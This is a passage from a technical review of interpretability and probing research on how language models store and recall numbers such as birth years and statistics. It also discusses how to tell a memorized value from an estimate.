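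Birth year therefore seems to dominate, and the model may estimate when someone started work partly from when they were born. A probe that fits one date well may be reading another date, or the person's general era. This would matter little for placing someone in the right decade, but a person's birth year and first year of work usually end in different digits, so a direction they share cannot supply the last digit of both.

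Other numbers in the prompt also affect these directions. When Takagi and colleagues put example questions and answers before the real question, the hidden states and the final answers shifted towards the average of the example answers. The effect on the answers grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models. A probe at the end of the question therefore measures a mixture of what the model has stored about the entity and what appeared earlier in the prompt.

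### A rough magnitude or an exact value?

The model may hold only a rough magnitude at the name and store the exact digits separately, or it may hold the exact value there in a form that linear regression does not detect. A result on county populations shows why the question is open. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared its answers with the predictions of a linear model trained on the hidden state at the last token.

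Llama 3's written answers gave the exact populations of many counties, especially large ones. The model must therefore have stored those values somewhere, even though linear regression on the hidden state just before the answer gave only close estimates. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages in arrears, the regression was more accurate than the written answers.

Studies of numbers in the prompt support the idea that linear regression misses exact values. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) used circular probes, which arrange the ten digits around a circle so that 9 is next to 0, and read each digit from an angle. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, these probes identified every number in the validation set. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used a similar method, based on sine waves,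 to decode the vectors of number tokens almost perfectly in several models, though OLMo 2 32B was an exception. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the method to numbers in ordinary sentences, at every layer of six models.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a formula that combines magnitude and digits. It describes the hidden state for a number a as a weighted combination of

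a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term grows steadily with the number and gives its magnitude. The terms with T = 10 repeat every ten numbers, so they have the same values for 1987 and 1997 and identify the last digit. If models represented recalled years this way, the hidden state would contain the exact year, but a regression could detect only the first term.

The evidence on this question comes from numbers that the model has just read or can calculate from the prompt. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), for example, nonlinear probes recovered the digits of a model's answers to three-digit arithmetic problems in the deeper layers, where linear probes did poorly. Recalling a birth year may work differently, because the prompt contains no digits to copy or combine.

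Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, came closer to testing what a model encodes about a number before writing it. They gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers to continue and trained nonlinear probes on the hidden states at the last token before its forecast. The probes identified the order of magnitude of the coming number more than 90% of the time, although this is visible in Llama 2's output only from how many digits it writes.

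For series between −1 and 1, the probes' typical error was about 0.12 when predicting the number the model would write if it always took the most probable token, and about 0.08 when predicting the average of 100 sampled forecasts. The probes did much better than simple guesses based on the series, but they did not recover exact digits. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the number the model writes is harder to predict because it depends partly on choosing one digit at a time. This result may not carry over to a birth year that the model has memorized, because a forecast has no stored answer.

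The edits to Popper's birth year provide a small clue. If the model stored the last digit separately and the edits changed only the magnitude, the new years should still end in 2. A few do, such as 1932 and 1882, but most do not. Either the edits disturbed the stored digit or the model based the last digit on the digits it had already written.

For recalled dates, there is strong evidence that the model represents a rough magnitude at the name, since researchers can both read it and use it to change the answer. Nobody has yet shown that the exact year is there too. A ten-way probe for the last digit alone, trained on years that the model recalls correctly, would test this more directly than any of these regressions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) comes close because it measures a single digit of the answer. It fits a direction to the true birth years of people born from 1900 to 1999 and then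 reads Llama 2 7B's predictions after "was born in 19". But the next digit is the decade, so the test leaves out the last digit of the year. If a last-digit probe at the name did no better than the 10% expected by chance, the model might still look up that digit later, once it has written the decade.

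## How are the later digits and date parts produced?

Once a model has generated the first three digits of a birth year, they become part of its input. The model may have already determined the last digit, or it may retrieve it at this point or predict it from the first three. Few experiments on the recall of numbers distinguish between these possibilities, and much of the evidence therefore comes from studies of words, arithmetic and invented biographies.

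### From one digit chunk to the next

Suppose someone asks Llama 3 for Carl Jung's birth year, 1875, which it writes as 187 and 5. After the 187, the model produces the next token in four steps:

1. The software adds 187 to the text. The token's vector is the same whoever the question is about.
2. The vector enters the bottom layer at a new position, which is now the last one. The hidden states at earlier positions stay as they were, because no position can read the positions after it.
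3. In each layer, the new position can read Jung's name, the words of the question and the position that predicted 187.
4. The new position predicts the next token, which should be 5.

The token 187 specifies only the decade, so anything specific to Jung has to reach the position that predicts the last digit through attention. Attention in a given layer reads the earlier positions as they were on entering that layer. If the model works out the 5 in a late layer while it is predicting 187, the next position has only a few layers left to read it.

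### Three hypotheses and their predictions

- **Planning:** the position that predicts 187 already holds the 5, and the next position copies it from there.
- **Fresh lookup:** the position of 187 reads the name again and retrieves the last digit from it.
- **Prefix completion:** the model writes whichever digit usually follows 187 in a year, without using the name.

Albert Einstein is a useful comparison because his birth year, 1879, has the same first token as Jung's. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the last digit.

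| Experiment | Planning | Fresh lookup | Prefix completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply 187 for both men | 9 for Einstein, 5 for Jung | 9 for Einstein, 5 for Jung | Same digit for both |
| In Jung's run, replace the hidden states at the position that predicts 187 with Einstein's | Changes to 9 | Stays at 5 | No change |
| Stop the position of 187 from reading the name | Little change | Accuracy falls to the base rate | No change |
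| Stop the position of 187 from reading the position that predicted it | Accuracy falls to the base rate | Little change | No change |

A model that gives both years correctly cannot be relying on the prefix alone. If last digits were evenly spread, completing the number from its prefix would be right about one time in ten, and more often for numbers with a typical ending, such as rounded populations that end in 000. GPT-2 can also produce a sensible ending without recall, since its greater-than circuit picks a plausible end year for a war.

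Planning and fresh lookup are harder to tell apart. Words between the name and the answer, such as "born", may hold copies of information about Jung, so the model could still use those copies if only the name were blocked. A model might also use both methods, in which case neither block would change much on its own. Editing the name doesn't distinguish them either. Heinzerling and Inui shifted Karl Popper's birth year by editing the hidden states at his name along one direction, but both a plan and a later lookup would have used the edited name.

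The most informative of these experiments, replacing Jung's hidden states with Einstein's, needs exactly the kind of pair that first-token studies leave out.

### Predicting later tokens from a current hidden state

If a model plans a number, a probe on the hidden state that predicts the first chunk should also be able to predict the later ones. Researchers have mostly tested this with ordinary text. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues trained probes to predict later tokens from a single hidden state. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that this worked up to four tokens ahead, but only at some layers, and that Wu and colleagues (2024) found little signal in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

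Newer work also finds that models' foresight fades quickly. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers had three models continue 1,200 passages from a large text collection and trained linear probes to predict each token from earlier hidden states. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were not clearly better than a baseline based only on how common each token was. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar decline over the next eight tokens of models' written reasoning, especially on tests that rely on factual knowledge. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

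These limits are weak evidence against the planning of numbers, because the rest of a number is only a few tokens away. The last digit of a year comes one token after 187 in Llama 3 and three tokens after the opening 1 in Qwen. But a successful probe at that distance would not prove planning, because the hidden state might hold only the person's era, and the probe could guess some later digits from that.

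Models predict a later token in advance more reliably when the next token depends on it. The choice between "a" and "an", for example, depends on how the following word starts. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a Future Lens probe used the hidden state at this choice to predict the following word. Its top-five agreement with the model's own predictions reached about 90%, but was much lower on randomly chosen tokens. Recalling a birth year doesn't require this kind of advance prediction, since a model can write 187 correctly without having determined the last digit.

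*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used artificial grammar and path-finding tasks to measure how much a model's computation before its output had in common with its states at each later token. The early computation carried information about later tokens as well as the next one. In path-finding, more of it seemed to go toward the last token, perhaps because that token was less uncertain. This result may not carry over to years, because the last digit of a year is often the most uncertain token.

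Piskorz and colleagues studied numbers that Llama 2 forecasts rather than recalls. Their probes estimated both the number and how much the model's forecasts would vary over 100 samples. The predicted width of the middle half of the forecasts correlated strongly with the actual width. This suggests that the hidden state held information about a range of possible numbers before the first digit, and that sampling the digits determined which one appeared. The model might also hold a range of years for an uncertain birth year until it writes one.

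### A second digit held in advance

The strongest evidence that a model can hold a later digit comes from arithmetic. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, written as text or shown as images. The model writes one digit per token. The researchers turned off its reasoning mode and asked for the result alone, so it could not write out intermediate steps.

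They studied the hidden state at the last position before the answer, in layer 43 of 48. By training on pairs of problems, they found 22 directions in this state that controlled the answer. When they replaced one problem's values along these directions with another's, the model wrote the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and the input format.

Juan and colleagues then divided the space spanned by these directions into two parts. The output layer uses nine of the dimensions to tell the ten digits apart. The other 13 have almost no effect on the digit the model is about to write, but they still identify the number. On values left out of training, a method using only these 13 dimensions picked the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

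The decisive test used pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. Swapping only the 13 hidden dimensions left the first digit in place, with a probability of 0.965. In 77.6% of cases, the second digit changed to the other answer's, turning 52 into 57. The first digit was the same either way, so the change could not have come from the text. The information presumably passed from the edited position to the next one in the few remaining layers. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, showed the same pattern.

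Planning predicts this outcome, but addition can require a model to work ahead. To write the 5 in 17 + 35 = 52, it has to account for the carry from 7 + 5. Writing the 187 in Jung's birth year, 1875, doesn't depend on the final 5. The experiment therefore shows that a model can hold a digit and use it one step later, but not that it does so when it recalls a year. The same exchange between people whose birth years share a prefix, such as Einstein (1879) and Jung, would test that directly.

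### Reading the subject again

The closest evidence for fresh lookup comes from lists of names. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only lists with three correct answers, which left 116 to 1,285 for each model and topic.

Researchers used causal tracing to find which parts of the text affected the next answer. They added noise to the subject in one test and to the answers already written in another. In both tests, restoring the most influential attention or MLP activations raised the probability of the next answer by about 55 percentage points. The models therefore relied on both the subject and their own earlier answers.

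The subject and the earlier answers had different effects. Yan and Jia blocked the last position from reading the subject and compared the MLPs' output with and without the block. At every step of the list, access to the subject led the MLPs to raise the scores of all three answers, including any that the model had already given. Access to an earlier answer lowered that answer's score in the late layers, which prevented repetition. It also raised the scores of the remaining answers, though by less than the subject did. Yan and Jia suggest that the model may be reusing work it did for the earlier answers, since it promotes all three from the start.

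When a model lists several answers, it returns to the subject for each one, but it has already given some weight to the later answers. This suggests both fresh lookup and planning. The model could produce numbers similarly, using both the subject's name and the first digits to predict the next chunk.

The analogy is loose, however. Yan and Jia measured only the first token of each answer, so they did not study how a model gets from the first token of a city's name to the second. A model also has to avoid repeating items in a list, but numbers often repeat digits, so a model that lowered the score of every digit it had already written would have trouble with 1999.

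Their results also suggest caution in interpreting knockouts. When they stopped the last position from attending to itself, the MLPs raised the answers' scores further, apparently compensating for the change. If recalled numbers have a similar backup, blocking one route could make it look unimportant even though the model normally uses it.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that the knockout introduced by Geva and colleagues damaged recall of single facts most in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. The knockout applies to the prediction of the answer's first token. Moving it one position later, to the token 187 in Jung's case, would show whether the model must attend to the name again to predict the last digit.

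### Birth dates in invented biographies

The best evidence on recalled dates comes from models trained on biographies of invented people, because researchers can control everything a model reads about each person. In the paper series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 such people. Part 3.1 covers how the models store facts, and Part 3.2 covers how they use them.

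Each biography has six sentences, which give a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. One begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The years run from 1900 to 2099 and the days from 1 to 28. The researchers drew the year, month and day independently at random, so neither the month nor the university helps predict the year.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their main model, which used the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters), only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. They counted an answer as correct only if all of it matched.

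Fine-tuning could not make up for uniform training text. When each person had one biography and the sentences always came in the same order, the model learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. But after fine-tuning on questions about half the people, it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. It did better on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. With five differently worded biographies per person and shuffled sentences, average accuracy rose to 96.6%.

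Probes suggested that this was because the model trained on single biographies had learned to predict each fact from the facts before it in the text, rather than from the person's name. A probe on that model could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

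For birth dates, these probes predicted only the first token, the month. There are 67,200 possible dates, more than the number of people available to train a probe, so Allen-Zhu and Li did not try to predict the whole date. A nearly perfect score for "birth date" therefore doesn't show whether the year could be predicted. Probes for the other attributes predicted both the first token and the whole answer, and whole-answer accuracy was below 100% for long answers such as universities.

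### Asking for the year alone

In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li started from the same trained models and asked for one part of the date, with questions such as "What is the birth year of Anya Briar Forger?" They again fine-tuned on half of the people and tested on the rest. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, because it had worked better than training all the weights.

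The table gives accuracy on the people left out of fine-tuning. The figures for the full date and the year come from conference slides for *Physics of Language Models*, and those for the month and day come from related experiments in Part 3.2.

| Part requested | Accuracy | What had to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full date | 100% | Month, day and year |
| Month | 99% | Month |
| Day of the month | 82.3% | Day |
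| Year | 20% | Whole year |

The later a part came in the date, the less often the model could give it alone. The model did better on years than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 of them, so it had some direct link between names and years. But for about four in five people, it could give the year only after the month and day.

The likely reason is the order of the training text. Every time the model learned to predict 1996 for Anya Briar Forger, the text before it contained both her name and "October 2". Training never required the model to find the year from the name alone.

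The model could not have produced the year from the month and day alone. There are 336 possible combinations of month and day, so about 300 of the 100,000 people share each one, and their years are random. To reach 100% on full dates, the model had to combine the name with the parts of the date it had already written. This rules out prefix completion for these dates and favours a form of fresh lookup in which the earlier parts help identify the fact.

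It is also evidence against a complete plan, because if the hidden states at the name had already held 1996 in an accessible form, fine-tuning on 50,000 people should have taught the model to write it. The year might still have been there in a form that fine-tuning could not extract. A probe for the year alone, with only 200 options, could check this.

A study that followed the first-token convention would have tested only the month. It could have reported that birth dates are stored at the name, even though the year mostly wasn't available there.

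The result concerns parts of a date more than the digits within a year, because with GPT-2's tokenizer the model often wrote the year as a single token. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained Llama and Mistral architectures with those models' tokenizers, which they say split a year into four tokens. The accuracies for days and years differed somewhat, but the overall pattern was the same.

The argument about order may apply even more strongly to digits, because writers can reorder the parts of a date but not the digits of a year. In Llama 3's training text, the 5 in 1875 always follows 187, so the model never has to learn the last digit of Jung's birth year from his name alone.

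### How the order of a date matters

Results for employers and their cities support the explanation based on order. In these biographies, the employer determines the city. When the employer always came first in the training text, models could give the employer and then the city, but had trouble giving the city first. The slides for *Physics of Language Models* list accuracies of 98% for employer first and 5% for city first. When the sentences in the training biographies were shuffled, models were nearly perfect in both orders.

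Shuffling sentences does not change the order within a date. Allen-Zhu and Li also used more natural biographies written by a Llama model, but these contain dates such as "2nd October 1996", which still put the year last. Training on some dates written as 1996-10-02 would presumably have taught the model to find the year from the person's name.

A different kind of training gives some support for this. In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of the model to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, as BERT does. It did poorly on most attributes but well on full birth dates. They explain that the month, day and year are independent of one another, so the model links each to the person's name. This training also sometimes hides all three at once, which leaves the name as the only useful clue.

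If large models have the same weakness, their recall of a date could depend on the format requested. A model that has seen someone's birth date only as "October 2, 1996" might write it correctly in that form but get the year wrong when asked for the date as YYYY-MM-DD, because the year comes first. A test that asks only for the year could therefore underestimate what the model has stored about dates it has seen only in the first form. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training models to predict several tokens at once could help with partial recall.

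### Real people and larger models

Text about real people offers more ways to learn a birth year. The year can appear alone ("born in 1879") or in a pair of life dates (1879–1955), and mentions of contemporaries and events indicate the period. Large models answer direct questions about the years of well-known people, as Llama 2 did for Popper. The effect is more likely for obscure people whose birth appears in the training text only as a full date.

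Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern with invented biographies of up to 5 million people and models about 5.5 times as large. But even those models had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained only on biographies.

A related test on larger models is whether they can use a date without writing it. In a later version of Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that GPT-4 gave the correct full birth date for 99% of 4,779 celebrities on Wikipedia. But when it had to answer yes or no immediately to whether someone was born in an even month, it was right only 50.7% of the time, which is about chance.

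They also asked GPT-4 which of two people was born earlier:

| People compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 81.6% |
| Both born 1900–1950 | 71.1% |
| Both born 1900–1910 | 52.3% |

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of relevant training data explains the differences. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 could use only a rough date before writing anything. Two people born between 1900 and 1910 are three or four years apart on average, so a rough date is rarely enough to put them in order. This explanation would fit the evidence that a person's era is easier to recover from the hidden states at their name than the exact year.

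Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed on such examples in October 2024, and later confirmed the same failures in Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7. GPT-4 could answer correctly if it wrote out the dates first.

None of these tests covers the year alone, so they do not show whether large models share the small models' difficulty. The closest test of a single digit is one of Allen-Zhu and Li's examples, whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year, because the answer depends only on the last digit. A wrong answer could mean the digit was not available before the rest of the year, or that the model had the digit but could not tell whether it was odd. A current model would have to answer with its reasoning turned off, since otherwise it could write out the full date first and read the last digit from it.

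## How can a remembered number be told from a good estimate?

A model that recognizes a name as a Victorian novelist's can start the birth year with 18 without any other information about the person. If it also associates the name with certain books or friends, it can probably guess the decade. But it could hardly guess the last digit, because nothing about Victorian novelists makes 1815 more likely than 1816. Correct final digits are therefore strong evidence that a model remembers a number, once researchers have allowed for luck, while correct leading digits are only weak evidence.

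### How much one digit proves

Bayes' rule puts a figure on this:

odds of memory given the digits = odds beforehand × P(digits correct if remembered) / P(digits correct if estimated).

A model that has memorized a number gets its digits right nearly every time. A model that is only estimating gets the final digit right about one time in ten, and the final three about one time in a thousand. One correct final digit multiplies the odds that the model has memorized the number by about 10, and three multiply them by about 1,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has memorized the population of a small town. One correct final digit raises the chance to 9%, and three raise it to 91%. The 18 that begins a nineteenth-century novelist's birth year barely changes the odds, because the model would also get it right when estimating.

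The one-in-ten figure assumes that the estimate is too imprecise to favor any last digit. If a model's estimates of birth years have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of nine years, it gets the last digit right 11% of the time when it has the right decade. This rises to 23% with a standard deviation of two years and 41% with one year.

Final digits can also be right for other reasons. Writers often round numbers, so a guess that ends in three zeros may match because the recorded figure was rounded. A model may work out an exact value from other facts, such as a birth year from an age at death. Among 1,000 estimates, about one will have three correct final digits by luck. Researchers therefore measure how often the digits match across many numbers and compare that rate with the rates for numbers they know the model could or could not have memorized.

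### Memorized values and unseen values

*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recall molecular properties from well-known datasets or estimate them. The three datasets, all public before 2018, covered solubility, lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water) and atomization energy (the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms). Nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families received each molecule's structure as a string of characters and had to give the property's value without examples or reasoning.

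For comparison, the researchers added 41 standard atomic weights and 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly seen. They also added measurements of antiviral potency published in 2025, after the models' training data ended.

They counted matches only for true values with at least three significant digits, because a value such as 0.5 is easy to match by luck. Their main statistic is retention, given by the ratios m₂/m₁ and m₃/m₂, where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of answers that match the true value to one, two and three significant digits. Remembered values should still match at the second and third digits, so both ratios should be close to 100%. For estimates that are right only in the first digit, the ratios should be about 10%.

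| Values | Correlation with true values | Match to three digits | m₂/m₁ | m₃/m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 1.00 | 95–100% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points | 0.88 | 16–78% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Solubility | 0.78 | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Atomization energy | 0.01 | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Antiviral potency (unseen) | 0.37 | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

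The ranges in the first two rows cover different models. The solubility row shows most clearly why accuracy alone can mislead. The correlation is 0.78, but the second and third digits are correct only about as often as chance. The models seem to infer a rough value from the structure rather than remember it, as they must for the antiviral data.

The boiling points look like a mixture of remembered and estimated values. If remembered values always keep matching and the others match 10% of the time, a retention of 81.7% means the models remembered about 80% of the values whose first digit they got right. The 17.8% for atomization energy is above 10% but isn't a sign of memory, because the second digits in that dataset are unevenly distributed, which makes them easier to guess.

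Busch and colleagues caution that their test detects only exact recall, so it cannot rule out approximate recall. Their figures do limit it, though. A memory accurate to within 1% or 2% would usually preserve the second digit and raise the first ratio well above 10%, so any memory of these datasets must be very rough or cover few molecules.

The researchers also tried to prevent the models from recalling the boiling points by disguising the task. Hiding the property's name did not prevent recall. Rescaling the values also failed with the stronger models, which could work out the change from examples. Retention fell to chance only when the researchers also disguised the molecules. We would expect this if the models were using memory, since a model has to recognize an entity before it can recall a fact about it.

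### Economic figures before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot remember a figure that did not exist when its training data ended. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, used this to test GPT-4o, whose data ended in October 2023. They asked it for economic figures and share prices on given dates from 1990 onwards, usually giving it no other information. The table shows the average size of its errors.

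| Figure requested | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| The same, with the previous two closes in the prompt | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Share prices, largest fifth of companies | 11.3% | 27.3% |
| Share prices, smallest fifth of companies | 24.7% | 97.8% |

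The US government publishes the unemployment rate to a tenth of a point. If GPT-4o also answered in tenths, an average error of 0.03 means at least about two-thirds of its answers were exactly right. For the monthly change in payroll employment, the average error over the ten years before the cutoff rounded to 0.00%, so nearly every digit must have been correct. After the cutoff, the average error was 97%.

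The comparison makes estimation look a little worse than it is, because GPT-4o can estimate a value for 2005 from remembered values for nearby months but has to extrapolate for 2024. The post-cutoff samples are also small, with only 17 months of unemployment figures. But interpolation cannot explain the best results. In a variant covering 2009 to 2023, the average error for the S&P 500 was at most 0.05%, much less than the index typically moves in a day, so GPT-4o must have remembered the values for many individual days.

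A small error can be weak evidence of memory. In the row with the previous two closes, GPT-4o was off by only 0.64% on days it could not have seen, about the same as its error from memory alone. Repeating the previous day's value would probably do about as well. The direction of the change from the day before is better evidence, as GPT-4o got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after it. Direction carries at most one bit, so a single correct answer means little, but 81% over 8,488 days is strong evidence of memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) bases a test for memorization on this kind of coarse question.

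Lopez-Lira and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the front-page headlines of *The Wall Street Journal* for one day and asked for the date. For headlines from before the cutoff, it got the year right 98% of the time, the month and year 90% and the exact day 47%. When it got the month and year right, it also got the day right 52% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing among the month's issues. But that rate was still 38% for headlines from after the cutoff, so much of the accuracy on the day may come from clues in the headlines, such as a scheduled event.

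Later work on forecasting also found lower accuracy when the model could not rely on memory. In *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation were comparable to standard benchmarks when it simulated forecasting in the past, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date.

### Numbers that a model knows roughly

For many statistics, models' answers are too close for a blind guess and too far off for exact memory. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 national statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. They measured the error between an answer a and the true value b as

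error = |a − b| / max(a, b).

An error of 0.4 means the smaller number is 60% of the larger. The best model averaged 0.19, and most averaged near 0.4. Errors also varied by region, from an average of 0.32 for North America to 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa.

Populations were easier, with an average error as low as 3.6%. National populations range from thousands to over a billion, so a model needs to know something about each country to come that close. But an error of 3.6% usually preserves only the first digit and sometimes the second, so it doesn't show whether the model had memorized a figure or only its approximate size. Checking the final digits in WorldBench wouldn't show this either, because its true values are averages over three years, and a model that perfectly remembered one year's population would still be slightly wrong.

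Naming a source is not evidence that the model remembered the number, either. The average error was 0.465 across 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank, which was the source of the true values.

Newer studies still find that models are weak at recalling local statistics and dates. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, built a benchmark of over 12,000 questions about places, and models had serious problems with numerical reasoning and calibration on the questions based on census data. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on past events. In one example, a model recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy in 2024 but dated the ceremony to 22 September instead of 15 September. Both dates were Sundays, so the model may have recalled a Sunday in September and estimated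 which one.

A partly remembered number can look like an estimate. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored in too little detail. In its theory, a model can store a fact exactly only if it has at least log₂ K bits of memory for it, where K is the number of possible answers. A birth year in the twentieth century requires 6.64 bits. A model with half that much memory for the fact could keep the decade but lose the last digit, and its answers would look just like those of a model that had inferred the decade from the person's career.

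Wrong final digits are therefore weaker evidence that a model hasn't memorized a number than correct ones are that it has. The model may also have stored the number exactly but failed to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their factual questions to such retrieval failures.

### Calculation errors scattered across the digits

The pattern of wrong answers is another clue. If a model holds a number as a magnitude, its mistakes should cluster around the right value, but if it holds each digit separately, it can miss by 10 or 100 by getting one digit wrong and the rest right.

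Levy and Geva, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found the second pattern in arithmetic. They tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

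Llama 3 has a single token for each of these totals, so the scatter cannot come from writing the digits one at a time. It could come from the addition itself, because a mistake in carrying also changes the answer by 10 or 100. Levy and Geva avoided this problem with a second task, in which the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. The model was right for 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. A model comparing magnitudes should have done best on the hundreds.

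They also edited the hidden state of a number to shift one digit by five, so that 375 should become 325, and asked the model to add zero. The model gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% when the edit treated the number as a point on a straight line of magnitude. The separate digits therefore influence the output, though most edits missed their exact target.

### Calculation errors that favour small digits

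Wrong answers can also show which digits a model favors when it is unsure. Shao and colleagues found that digits in training text follow Benford's law, and tested whether models reproduce its uneven digit frequencies. They built seven sets of more than 1,000 problems each, including arithmetic, simple equations and number sequences, with all ten digits equally common in the correct answers.

All six open models tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were rare. The imbalance was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer, where it closely followed Benford's law. The researchers could not analyze the first wrong digit for Llama 3.1 or OLMo, whose tokens contain several digits.

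Using the logit lens, Shao and colleagues traced the preference for 1 over larger digits to the last few layers, where the probability of 1 rose faster. The MLPs there contributed much more than attention did. They then scored how strongly each MLP neuron favours each digit. Summed over the whole model, these scores had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text.

To test for causation, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. The share of 1s in the answers fell in all four models tested, on four kinds of problem. In Mistral's answers about roots, for example, it fell from 21.6% to 10.7%.

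The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The change corrected between 0.18% and 5.05% of all answers, but it also made some correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy moved by only −1.42 to +1.34 percentage points. For Qwen 2.5 on roots, it corrected 4.96% of answers and must have made about 5.8% wrong. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons make models write 1 more often, but weaker evidence that they cause many wrong answers, since almost any disturbance would correct a few. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the training text caused the bias.

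### What mistakes in recall would suggest

Recall would produce scattered errors only if the model stored a remembered number as separate digits that could fail independently. The limited evidence suggests that it doesn't. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly US statistics, ten times each. It was close on unemployment and inflation, but for GDP growth it followed the business cycle and missed many of the sharp quarterly swings. Its answers blended the first published figure with later revisions, whichever the researchers requested, and seemed to drift towards figures from neighbouring quarters. This blending suggests errors in magnitude rather than in separate digits. However, the model reasoned step by step before answering, so it may have been estimating deliberately.

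The preference for small digits would carry over if an unsure model relied on how common each digit is in text. But when recalling a year, it has better information, such as which years are common for that kind of person. Many population figures start with 1, so a wrong guess that starts with 1 may be sensible. The last digits of birth years would make a fairer test because they are nearly evenly spread. An excess of 1s and 2s among the model's wrong last digits would suggest the same bias, although researchers would have to allow for people's habit of rounding to 0 and 5.

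An answer of 1873 for Carl Jung's birth year, 1875, could be a good estimate or a memory missing its last digit. Researchers might distinguish the two by looking at errors across many people's birth years. Estimates should mostly miss by a year or two, while a lost last digit could be replaced by any of the other nine. An error of exactly one year could also come from calculating the birth year from an age, since someone aged 35 during 1910 could have been born in 1874 or 1875.

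A wrong decade usually suggests that the model estimated the year from the person's era, especially if the last digit is wrong too. An estimate in the wrong decade should have the right last digit only about 10% of the time. A clearly higher rate would mean that the model stored the last digit separately from the decade. It would also count against the idea that the model needs the correct first digits to look up the last one, since it would have found the right last digit after writing the wrong decade.

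A number with the right digits but the wrong scale suggests memory. Akhisar's population is 173,026, and a model with only a rough idea of the town's size might write 150,000. If it wrote 1,730,260 instead, that would be hard to explain as an estimate. A test that checks only Llama 3's first token would miss this mistake if the numbers were written without commas, because both would start with the token "173".

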